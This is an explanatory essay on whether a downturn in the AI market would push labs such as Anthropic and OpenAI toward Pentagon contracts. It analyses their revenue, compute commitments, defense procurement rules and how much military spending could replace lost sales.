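# Would a commercial downturn push AI labs toward defense contracting?

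## The question, and how labs and defense contracts are paid for

AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, that train the most advanced general-purpose AI models. They earn most of their money from businesses and consumers, but they spend so much on computers that they also rely on investors, lenders and the large cloud companies. They also sell to the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025. In mid-2025, the Pentagon awarded each of these four labs an agreement worth up to $200 million, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

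Would a commercial downturn push AI labs further toward defense contracting? *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), a comment from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes a hypothetical future in which companies short of money leave uncertain consumer markets for defense and national security contracts as an "economic survival strategy". Part of the reasoning has proved wrong, since it assumed that language models were hitting a plateau and they were not. But the argument about money doesn't depend on a plateau, because investors can lose patience even with a technology that works.

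The question matters in December 2026 because the leading labs' revenue is still growing fast, but the outlook for funding has begun to worsen, with AI shares falling sharply in November. The labs have also committed to buying computing capacity years ahead, on the assumption that both customers and investors will keep providing money.

The worry runs together four claims that are better kept apart:

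1. Commercial income or funding weakens.
2. Labs, or the investors behind them, respond by seeking military customers.
3. Those customers become important enough to change how a lab behaves.
4. The changes in behavior affect safety and international competition.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A lab might lose a third of its sales and respond by training smaller models and cutting staff, without seeking defense work. It might pursue military contracts aggressively but win so little that nobody at the lab would relax a rule to keep them. Or it might come to depend on the Pentagon and test its models more thoroughly because the Pentagon insists on it.

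The events these claims predict could also happen for reasons other than a downturn. Labs signed defense agreements in 2025 while their sales were booming, so a defense contract signed during a slump would not by itself show that the slump caused it. A lab might likewise loosen its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, because it needs the income, because it is yielding to political pressure, or because its managers have changed their minds.

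Answering this question takes several kinds of evidence. Economic reasoning suggests why labs might or might not turn to the military, and company accounts and government budgets show how much money is involved. Earlier slumps in chips, supercomputers and internet companies provide examples of what firms did when commercial customers left. Researchers have also run statistical studies of firms that sell to governments, and have surveyed and interviewed people in AI companies. The most direct evidence on safety effects comes from contracts, usage policies, patents, company disclosures and testing rules. Work on international competition relies on formal models of races and on what the US and China have done.

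### What a lab spends, and whose money it is

A lab's largest cost is computing power. Some of it runs the models for customers, and the rest goes into experiments and training future models. Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share offering in October 2026, so its finances are unusually easy to follow. In the first half of the year it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and far more on computing for research and development, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The other big cost is staff, whom labs pay partly in shares, so a fall in a lab's valuation also cuts their pay.

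Individual customers mostly buy monthly subscriptions, while businesses mostly pay by use, at a price per token (a fragment of text that the model reads or writes). About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers who pay by use. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the company's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". That makes it vulnerable, because customers who pay by use can use less. Labs also like to publish run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a lab can report a record run rate without ever earning that sum.

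Investors supply much of the rest by buying shares, and some of them are also the lab's suppliers. Google and Amazon sell Anthropic computing power, own part of the company and have promised it further money, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Google has promised up to $20 billion through 2030, but it can defer part of that if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion, which it releases in steps as computing capacity comes into service.

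Labs also rely on debt, much of which isn't lent to the lab itself. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, describes one such deal, in which investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created for this one transaction. That company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the investors. The chip designer Broadcom, which profits from the sale, agreed to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75% interest, and the part without it pays 8.5%. Lenders charge more when they rely on the lab alone, but the gap overstates the value of Broadcom's promise because part of it reflects the order in which investors are repaid.

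A shortfall is dangerous because the computing contracts are long-term. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had signed purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, most of them for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30. The agreements with Microsoft, Google and Amazon set minimum payments that Anthropic owes "regardless of actual usage", and Zinner notes that Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract. But Anthropic's own customers can often cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

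Some of the total is less firm than the rest. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that either depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals or carry termination rights. These include a very large deal with SpaceXAI, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

A data center takes one to two years to build and reserve, so a lab has to order capacity based on a forecast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2026) that a lab would go bankrupt if it bought capacity expecting revenue to keep growing tenfold a year and the growth came a year late. He has also said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the tenth percentile of what it expects.

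A lab that reserves too little computing capacity can also lose money. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's sales outgrew its long-term capacity, so it rented more at short notice, which costs significantly more. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million while revenue rose. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the change mainly to $5 billion of short-term computing, along with a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. A loss at a lab therefore doesn't prove that its customers are leaving.

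A lab can have large spending commitments without being desperate for revenue. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its share offering. That would cover the first year's $70.7 billion in commitments and leave about $60 billion, not counting salaries or sales. A lab in that position has time to choose its customers, which a lab with a few months of cash lacks, so the appeal of military money probably differs a good deal between them.

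### Three kinds of downturn

"Commercial downturn" can mean a fall in sales to businesses and consumers, a fall in available investment, or both. A defense contract is a sale, so it can replace a lost customer fairly directly, but it replaces a lost investor only if the contract is large or persuades other investors to come back.

If businesses decide that they are paying for more AI than they need, or a rival cuts its prices, a lab's income from usage fees falls within weeks, but its minimum payments to cloud companies stay the same. A lab that misses its revenue targets may then not receive funding it was promised. Cutting research helps less than one might expect, because the lab has already contracted for much of the computing capacity that the research would have used.

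A funding shock can come while sales are still growing. If interest rates rise or lenders grow nervous, a lab that planned to borrow for its next data center has to pay more or wait. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, interprets the November sell-off as a reaction to how companies finance AI rather than to the technology. He cites the European Central Bank's finding that free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, turned negative this year at most of the giant US cloud providers. This matters to the labs because those companies are their suppliers, shareholders and guarantors. Even Google DeepMind has some exposure, though it can draw on the income of its parent, Alphabet.

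Epoch AI argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing. It had good evidence, since lenders put up nearly $50 billion for a buildout that Anthropic announced when its revenue was a small fraction of today's. But Broadcom or Google supported most of that lending, and all of it came before the sell-off. It therefore shows what lenders will do in a rising market when a strong company backs the borrower, but not what they will do when the backer's own shares are falling.

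The last possibility is a shakeout, in which the strong labs keep growing and the weak ones fail, sell themselves or shrink. Total spending on AI might not fall. Croucher points to the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Demand eventually caught up with the networks, but by then many of the companies that built them had gone under. In a shakeout, the labs with the most reason to seek Pentagon contracts would be the ones with the weakest models or the least cash, and the Pentagon might not want to buy from them.

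### How the Pentagon buys

The other transaction agreement has so far been the most important contract form for AI labs. It is legally binding but exempt from many of the laws and regulations that govern ordinary federal purchases, including rules on competition and pricing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The Pentagon can use it for research, prototypes and follow-on production of successful prototypes. The law counts a new application of commercial technology to a defense purpose as a prototype, so a lab's existing model, adapted for military planners, can qualify.

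These agreements appeal to labs because labs can negotiate terms from what the Government Accountability Office's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper", without first building the special accounting systems that ordinary defense contracts require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, also warns that these agreements can reduce oversight of costs. For ten of the 18 weapon systems GAO examined, officials planned to switch to a standard contract for production, partly so that they could see more of the contractor's costs.

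News reports about these agreements usually lead with the contract ceiling, which is the most the government may pay. A lab can count on only the obligation, which is the money the government has legally committed. The two can be far apart. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) gives OpenAI's June 2025 agreement a value of $200,000,000 and an obligation at signing of $1,999,998, or one percent. At the end of March 2026, the contract database HigherGov still showed about $2.0 million obligated in its record of the agreement, *HQ08832590012*, with the end date extended by a year to June 2027. OpenAI has also had other military money, such as a $3.5 million Cyber Command award that HigherGov lists as fully obligated.

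Gaps like this are common. On the same June day, the Air Force announced an aircraft electronics contract with a ceiling of $2.18 billion but obligated less than $9 million. Ceilings can also come down. The Army gave Microsoft an agreement worth up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, then cut the program and the value of the award after technical problems.

A supplier needs a program of record for steady income. This is a military program with its own continuing line in the budget. Congress still votes on the money each year, but the program's managers expect to request it again, so a company can plan around it. Prototype agreements don't come with that expectation. In fiscal 2024 the Pentagon obligated over $16 billion through prototype agreements and only $2 billion through the production agreements that can follow them. Some prototypes go into production under standard contracts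 instead, and GAO found that the Pentagon does not systematically track those. As a result, nobody can say what share of prototypes leads to lasting business, which a lab would want to know when planning its finances.

Much military work also happens on classified networks, which are separate from the public internet and open only to people with security clearances. To run a model there, a lab needs approved servers, permission to run its software on them and cleared staff to maintain it. A lab can get these by working with a company that already has them. In November 2024, Anthropic partnered with Amazon's cloud business and the defense software company Palantir to put its models into secure government systems, as R&D World reported.

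### One imaginary contract

Suppose a lab called Tern wants to sell the Army a model that helps officers plan supply shipments. The sums in this example are invented. Tern answers a Pentagon call with a short paper and a presentation, beats two rivals and signs a prototype agreement in June. The agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, the figure Tern mentions in its press release, but the initial obligation is $2 million.

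Under the agreement, Tern receives a fixed amount for each agreed step. In October it delivers a version that works on made-up shipping data. Officials test it against the criteria in the agreement and accept it, Tern sends an invoice for $800,000, and the money arrives some weeks later. By then Tern has paid for the engineers and the computing. The planners want to try the model on real data, which sits on a classified network. Getting the model onto that network takes Tern most of a year and requires renting space on a cloud company's approved servers. During that time, the Pentagon obligates another $10 million from a new year's budget.

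Two years after signing, the prototype works and the officers like it. Because Tern won the first agreement in a competition, the Pentagon can give it the production work without holding another. If that work will cost more than $100 million, a senior official must first find in writing that it is essential to national security, and the Pentagon must inform Congress. The Army also needs funding for the work, but it drew up its budget request long before the trial ended. If the Army asks for a budget line in its next request and Congress agrees, Tern may become part of a program of record. If not, the agreement expires without either side having breached it, and Tern has received $12 million of a possible $200 million while its computing bills came due every month.

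## Economic reasons for and against turning to military customers

Tern's contract would do little to help a company with monthly bills, and a healthy lab has better customers available. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides a lab's possible markets into businesses, consumers, governments and the lab's own internal use. People in the industry generally expect businesses to bring in the most money. A downturn would push labs toward defense only if it made military work more attractive or the alternatives less attractive.

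### What would push a lab toward the military

The plainest reason to seek military customers is to use computers that would otherwise sit idle. A lab's minimum payments to cloud companies don't fall with its sales, so serving a new customer on idle machines costs little beyond staff and support, and a contract that looked too small in a boom can look worth having. The lab can't leave the machines idle for long because, as CNAS points out, chip designers release better products every year or so and older chips lose value fast. Renting them out may not work in an industry-wide slump, when other companies have spare machines too. War on the Rocks' *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (2025) calls a chip glut "highly likely" if a correction significantly cuts demand.

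This reason applies only when sales fall. If investors pull back while customers keep buying, the lab has no idle machines, and military work has to compete with other customers' work for the same chips. The reason also depends on the terms of the lab's computing contracts. The financial data company PitchBook (2026) puts Anthropic's SpaceXAI deal at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but the 90-day exit clause would let Anthropic drop that capacity instead of finding other customers for it. And a lab can't use idle machines in an ordinary data center for classified work.

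Military demand also doesn't follow the business cycle. The Army has to plan supply shipments whether or not companies are cutting their software budgets, and its own budget depends on Congress and on wars. A lab whose other customers all cut back at once would value a buyer that kept spending.

A government contract may also help a lab borrow. Lenders find it hard to judge how much a lab will sell in three years, and they may take a signed contract as evidence that a demanding customer has examined the product and means to keep paying for it. *A Tale of Two Markets* (FitzGerald, 2026) reports that new capital in defense technology is concentrating in startups with production contracts, while startups that rely on prototypes and pilot projects struggle to raise more. Production contracts may be reassuring investors, or investors may simply be picking the stronger companies, which also win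 more of these contracts. The pattern suggests that a prototype agreement like OpenAI's would reassure lenders much less than a place in a program of record.

Losing the government's approval may also make it harder for an AI lab to raise money. In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which restricts its use in defense work. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports that Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, then told a court that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and would raise the cost of funding the company. Rao was making the company's case in a lawsuit, and a public blacklisting is much worse for a company than never having had a contract.

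### The hope of being too important to fail

A bank is "too big to fail" when its collapse would hurt so many others that the government would rather rescue it. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) applies the idea to AI. If officials see the leading AI companies as assets in a contest between states, today's spending could continue longer than the market alone would support, and governments might take over some of the cost of data centers. On this reasoning, a defense contract works partly as insurance, and a lab might want one even at a loss. Chatham House also concedes that the military market is too small to offset what the industry spends on AI, so the argument depends much more on the hope of rescue than on income from the contract.

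The aircraft maker Lockheed is a partial precedent. It got a government loan guarantee in 1971 after a commercial airliner, the TriStar, nearly ruined it, as the blogger Dubach recounts in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. Lockheed's trouble came from its civilian business, as the labs' would in a commercial downturn. But Lockheed was already a long-established builder of military aircraft, whereas the labs have a few recent defense agreements and sell models that can often replace one another.

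The Anthropic dispute casts doubt on the theory that military work insures a lab against collapse. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cites press reports that the military struggled to remove Anthropic's model, Claude, from critical systems. The administration blacklisted the company anyway. Hours after Anthropic lost its contract, OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The episode suggests that being useful to the military gives a lab little protection when a rival is ready to replace it, though a government that punishes an important supplier might still refuse to let it collapse. Even a rescue could save the models and the engineers while wiping out the shareholders, whom the insurance is supposed to attract.

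### What holds labs back

Military buying is slow, and prototype awards often don't lead to production. FitzGerald cites government auditors who reviewed 450 prototype awards that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, made between 2016 and 2023. Only 14% had led to production. The share was 51% among completed prototypes, which is the fairer figure for a company that expects to finish. Even so, a lab with six months of cash can't rely on a production contract that is this uncertain and takes so long to win.

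The Pentagon may be getting faster at buying new technology, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered quicker and riskier ways of acquiring it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). But it could also become quicker to drop a supplier. Forecast International's *Is Dual-Use Tech Entering a High(er) Risk Period?*, by the defense analyst Vincent Carchidi, describes a new Pentagon strategy under which officials could abruptly move money from a faltering program to a higher priority. A lab might therefore be paid sooner but be less able to count on further payments.

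A lab must pay for security clearances and approved servers before it earns any income from military work, and they cost about as much for a small contract as for a large one. This favors labs that got them while they had plenty of money. A lab that seeks military customers only once it is short of cash has to find a partner with the facilities and share the income.

Controversy over military work can lead staff to leave a lab. A backlash in 2018 led Google to limit its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, though several large technology companies now take part openly. Researchers have the most power over their employer when rivals are hiring. In a slump, fewer can afford to resign on principle, although researchers whose shares have lost value also have less reason to stay.

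Military work can also drive customers away, but the best-known example shows how hard the loss is to measure. Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the previous day on February 28, 2026, after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal. The app's daily US users fell 13% that day and a further 5% the next, but ended up only 2% below the week before. These figures cover a few days of app use, not revenue, and a lab loses little revenue when people delete a free app. Business customers matter more to most labs' income, and they can't switch suppliers as easily.

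Depending on the Pentagon also means depending on a single buyer with powers that no ordinary customer has. After Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Rao told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars in expected 2026 defense revenue was at risk, and that the effect across the whole business could reach multiple billions. Other Anthropic executives said private customers were backing away. One financial technology company halved a $10 million contract, and the dispute disrupted talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that Figma, a design software company that had built features on Claude, warned investors that its own sales to the government might suffer.

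Anthropic's revenue kept rising through the third quarter, so the worst of these fears hadn't come true by then. Still, the company warned in its October share prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). These risks give labs with no defense business a reason to stay away, but they give labs that already have some a reason to do what the buyer wants.

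Defense budgets can shrink too. US military spending fell steeply after the Cold War, and the industry merged into a few large companies. The government can also take money away from new technology without cutting the total budget. During the 2025 government shutdown, the administration paid troops partly by diverting $2.8 billion in unspent shipbuilding and research funds, according to Forecast International. A recession that hurt the labs would also reduce tax receipts, and Congress would find a software trial easier to cut than soldiers' pay.

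### Would a lab take a contract its customers dislike?

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a lab's size affects the choice. Let D be a year's income from a contested contract, c the cost of carrying it out, R the lab's commercial revenue for the year, and L the share of R that the lab loses because of the controversy. A lab that cares only about money accepts the contract if

D − c > L × R

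Suppose a defense contract pays $100 million and costs $40 million to fulfill, leaving $60 million, but taking it would lose the lab 0.5% of its commercial revenue. A lab with $40 billion in commercial revenue would lose $200 million in sales, so it would refuse. If its revenue fell to $8 billion, it would lose only $40 million, so it would accept. The break-even point is $12 billion in commercial revenue ($60 million divided by 0.005). The lab's decision changes because it has less revenue to lose, even though its principles and the Pentagon's offer stay the same.

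That assumes L stays the same in a slump, and it might not. If rivals with spare capacity are cutting their prices, an annoyed customer can switch to a cheaper provider, and L rises. At $8 billion in revenue, the lab changes its decision once L passes 0.75%.

| Commercial revenue (R) | Share lost (L) | Sales lost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 0.5% | $200 million | Refuse |
| $12 billion | 0.5% | $60 million | Break-even |
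| $8 billion | 0.5% | $40 million | Accept |
| $8 billion | 0.75% | $60 million | Break-even |
| $8 billion | 1% | $80 million | Refuse |

L could equally fall in a downturn, because businesses desperate to save money may buy the cheapest adequate model and stop caring who else uses it. The ChatGPT episode doesn't show which is more likely, since it happened in a boom. If its 2% drop in users had cut revenue by 2% for a full year, the break-even would be just $3 billion, but the drop may have lasted only days.

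In the model, each dollar of lost sales is a dollar of lost profit. That is nearly right in a slump, when the lab has to pay for its computers anyway. In a boom, a lab that is short of capacity can sell the departing customer's share to someone else, so controversy costs it less than L × R. This weakens the model's main result, because a busy lab has less reason to refuse military work.

Refusing a contract can also lose a lab money. In the example, the $40 billion lab is $140 million better off if it turns the contract down, but a government penalty of more than $140 million would reverse that. Rao's estimate for Anthropic was in the billions. Anthropic still refused, so it either expected to avoid most of the penalty or was considering something besides this year's income.

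A fall in funding is harder to account for. If investors leave but sales hold up, R doesn't change, so the answer doesn't either, unless the contract helps bring the investors back. The lab would also need the money soon. D is what the Pentagon pays in the year, not the contract ceiling. If it pays only $12 million and the work costs $40 million, the lab loses money even without any customer complaints. A lab that signs on those terms is betting that the contract will lead to production work or help it borrow.

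### Other ways out

A lab in trouble can try several other things, most of them quicker than winning a military contract.

A lab in a commercial downturn can raise prices, as Chatham House expected in its December 2025 comment. But competition makes that hard for any lab whose model isn't clearly the best. CNAS notes that within months of a leading model's release, a rival usually has a better one, and a free, downloadable model performs about as well as the original. A lab that has lost customers to cheaper competitors would probably lose more by raising prices.

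Advertising suits labs with large consumer audiences. OpenAI gets a larger share of its revenue from consumers than Anthropic does, and Google already has an advertising business. Advertising revenue could help a lab that has lost its investors but kept its users, though it would help less in a general recession, when companies also cut their advertising.

Layoffs save money quickly, but they don't reduce computing bills, and a lab that lays off researchers may fall behind on the next model. A merger can solve the funding problem at once if the buyer has other income. It may also bring the lab closer to the military, as when xAI merged into SpaceX, which already worked for the Pentagon.

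The government could also support a lab directly, by lending to it, guaranteeing its debts, buying its shares or paying for its data centers. This would give the lab public money without a military customer, though officials could attach conditions to a loan much as they do to a contract. Chipmakers could instead seek more sales to China. War on the Rocks predicts that in a market correction, they and other businesses would press for looser export controls to allow this.

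A lab could raise its prices, dismiss staff and bid for Pentagon contracts at the same time. But the alternatives to defense work make a lab less likely to need those contracts, particularly if it has a large consumer audience or a rich parent company.

### Who has forecast the shift

Several analysts and former officials have predicted that a downturn would bring AI companies and the military closer together. Their predictions rest on economic reasoning and on the contracts of 2025, and none of the forecasters measured how a lab responds when it loses income.

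Chatham House's December 2025 comment makes the most direct prediction of a turn to military customers. It cites weak consumer markets, reliable government spending and the Pentagon agreements of 2025. In its scenario, Chinese companies take over the civilian markets that American companies neglect. The 2026 research paper gives more of the reasoning, arguing that turning to government becomes more attractive as commercial growth disappears, and that AI companies already have a strong incentive to promote their products as tools of national power. This is plausible, but the incentive also exists in good times, so patriotic marketing is poor evidence that a lab is short of money.

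Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that if companies' commercial opportunities dry up, reliable government funding "could entice a lot of CEOs who might otherwise think twice." He was speaking in Breaking Defense's preview of 2026, *For defense AI, bubble, bubble, toil and … bargains?* Slow procurement has kept many companies away, and he added that the Pentagon would have to show that it can sign contracts quickly and buy well beyond pilot projects.

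The two other experts in the article were less sure that there would be a crash. Michael Groen, the retired Marine general who succeeded Shanahan at the center, didn't think it was fair yet to call the AI boom a bubble. He expected a shakeout with winners and losers, as happened when companies built the internet. Joshua Wallin, a researcher at CNAS, expected some thinning out among companies that sell similar office tools. He worried more about a leading lab failing, because most AI companies can't afford to train their own models and rely on someone else's.

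Wallin also doubted that a downturn would leave much cheap technology for the Pentagon to buy, since AI goes out of date without constant upgrades. He thought the most valuable resource might be any scientists and engineers the labs laid off, whom defense companies short of expertise could hire. Military AI would then benefit from the downturn even if no lab signed a contract, and the labs' usage policies would not apply to what their former employees built next.

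In Nextgov's *The AI bubble in Defense*, published in November 2025, Carchidi predicted that after a crash defense contractors would have less private capital for AI research, and that defense agencies in the US and elsewhere might take over basic research that companies had dropped. US defense agencies paid for much of the field's early work, but he doubted that Washington would be willing to do so again, because federal support for basic science has been waning. He named China, India and the Gulf states as governments that might step in instead. This research money could go to universities and specialist contractors as easily as to the labs.

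Investors can also move into defense without the labs doing so. Chatham House's research paper reports that worries about a bubble have already led some investors to move into other sectors, including defense technology. An investor who sells a stake in a lab to buy one in a drone maker leaves the lab with less money and no new customer.

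## Accounts and budgets: how much lost revenue defense could replace

None of these forecasters compared how much a lab could lose with how much the Pentagon spends on AI. Anthropic's share offering has made the potential loss much easier to estimate, but estimates of Pentagon spending still rely on incomplete records.

### What the labs earn, hold and owe

Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.555 billion in the second quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier, as Rijo reports. Four quarters at the third-quarter level would bring in $67.8 billion. But quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

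Much of the growth came from existing customers. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, and they could cut back just as fast. Price competition has also begun to reduce Anthropic's revenue. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts took off about $600 million between the second and third quarters, three times the $200 million ceiling on each of the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the labs.

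Anthropic has plenty of cash to absorb a bad year. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Mowshowitz points out that it had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Its November flotation then raised $81 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). Some of that money may have gone to existing shareholders, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for them to sell shares too.

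Anthropic's computing commitments are much larger than its cash. They totaled $895.4 billion at the start of November and $900.9 billion later that month. The $895.4 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the $895.4 billion before the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year. Its sales are $67.8 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, so if they stopped growing, Anthropic would be more than $30 billion a year short before paying its staff. It could cancel some of the commitments, and its cash and credit could cover a gap of that size for about four years.

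OpenAI's sales have stopped growing, at least for now. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter. Landymore reports that sales had grown 50% between the second and third quarters, and that people at the company blame the stall on customers not spending more, largely because the new GPT-6.2 model disappointed them.

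OpenAI is also less able than Anthropic to withstand a bad year. It had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, and it has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. At that rate, $20 billion would last less than five months, though it might last somewhat longer because operating losses usually include non-cash costs, such as shares given to staff.

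### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic's $67.8 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion measure revenue differently, so comparing them doesn't show that Anthropic sells a third more. OpenAI calculates its figure, a run rate, from current subscriptions and a projection of customers' future usage. Anthropic's figure is one quarter's actual revenue multiplied by four.

The labs also differ in how they count sales made through cloud companies. Suppose a business pays Amazon $100 to use Claude, and Amazon keeps $20 (an invented share). A lab that reports gross revenue would record $100 in sales and $20 in costs, while one that reports net revenue would record $80 in sales, though both receive $80. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) notes that Anthropic's gross reporting inflates its headline revenue compared with labs that report net.

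Gross reporting overstates the damage from a slump. When the customer in the example leaves, a lab that reports gross loses $100 of revenue but also stops owing Amazon $20. If all of Anthropic's sales worked this way, a $20 billion fall in its reported revenue would cost it $16 billion.

### The market in November and December 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, during the Nasdaq's worst week since March 2020. The technology-heavy US share index fell 10% that week, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September, making it more expensive to borrow for data centers. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress after promising to regulate AI more tightly and slow the construction of data centers. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had lost its chief executive in a scandal.

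*Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 14% on November 20 even though the company had reported runaway demand for its chips and raised its revenue outlook. Investors were not reacting to a shortage of customers, and the article lists tightening credit among the causes. The large cloud companies had less of their own money to fall back on, because free cash flow at most of them had turned negative during the year.

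Prices have swung widely since then. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. They reached $115.10 on the first day and closed at $88.91 on the second. *Wall Street ends a chaotic week on high* (2026) reports that they fell below $83 the following week and then recovered, while the S&P 500 had its best week since April 2025. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) shows the shares at $112.71 during trading on December 2.

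Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reports that AI shares fell again two days later, wiping out the whole market's gain for the week. The cloud company Oracle fell to its lowest share price in more than three years. Broadcom, which backs much of Anthropic's chip financing, also fell sharply.

The November fall began as a funding shock, since credit was tightening while sales at the labs and chip companies were still growing. By early December it looked more like the start of a shakeout. Anthropic had sold $81 billion of shares in the Nasdaq's worst week since 2020, while OpenAI couldn't complete a funding round a quarter of that size. It is too early to be confident about this, because the evidence covers only two labs and a few weeks. OpenAI's growth could resume if customers like its next model better, and Anthropic's customers may also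 have cut back since September 30, when its latest accounts end.

OpenAI's stall is the closest thing so far to a test of whether a lab in trouble turns to the military. In public, the company has talked about other markets. Its spokesman said that the advertising business was "scaling rapidly" and that it saw new commercial opportunities in areas like cybersecurity. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that the company pointed to those two businesses. This counts only slightly against the forecasts of a turn to defense, because a company seeking investors will talk about its most attractive markets, and governments buy cybersecurity products too.

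### What the Pentagon spends on AI

Totals for military AI spending often mix obligations with contract ceilings, or with budget requests that Congress may refuse. The ceilings of the four labs' 2025 agreements add up to $800 million, much of which the Pentagon may never pay.

The most useful total comes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, which found that nine notable AI companies together had more than $5.8 billion "earmarked" for defense work in the last fiscal year, with much higher contract ceilings. The $5.8 billion is about 0.6% of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion. "Earmarked" isn't a standard budget term, but the contrast with ceilings suggests it means something closer to obligations.

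The labs themselves probably receive much less than the $5.8 billion total. The Bulletin chose companies that had recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a sizable stake in a company that did, which can include large technology companies that sell the military many things besides AI models. The total is therefore best treated as a generous upper estimate of what labs now receive, although it leaves out smaller defense technology firms and any spending that doesn't appear in public records.

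The Pentagon is buying more AI than it used to. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) found significant growth in federal AI contracts. The Pentagon's use of other transaction agreements, the flexible contracts that the labs signed, has also grown, from about 1,700 awards in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024. The 2024 awards totaled $18 billion, an average of about $2.4 million each. Most did not involve AI labs, but the average gives a sense of how small a typical award is.

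Military sales were enough to change Palantir's fortunes because the company was much smaller than today's leading AI labs. Its defense revenue grew by an average of 50% a year over the past decade, and a surge in military work helped it become profitable in 2022. Yet according to the Bulletin, the Defense Department has paid Palantir a total of at least $1.4 billion since 2008, only slightly more than Anthropic took in during an average week of the third quarter.

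### How much of a loss a contract could replace

If a lab with Anthropic's third-quarter sales lost 30% of them, it would be short $20.3 billion a year, 3.5 times the $5.8 billion that all nine companies received together. Gross reporting may overstate that loss, but if cloud companies kept a fifth of every sale, it would still be about $16.3 billion, or 2.8 times the nine-company total. OpenAI's annualized revenue is already about $12 billion below its target, roughly twice that total.

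If the lab wins a $200 million agreement that runs for two years, as OpenAI's now does, and the Pentagon pays the full amount, the lab receives $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of its revenue before the slump. The same agreement would equal a far larger share of a smaller lab's revenue. The table also gives each lab's defense dependence after the slump, meaning the share of its revenue that comes from military customers.

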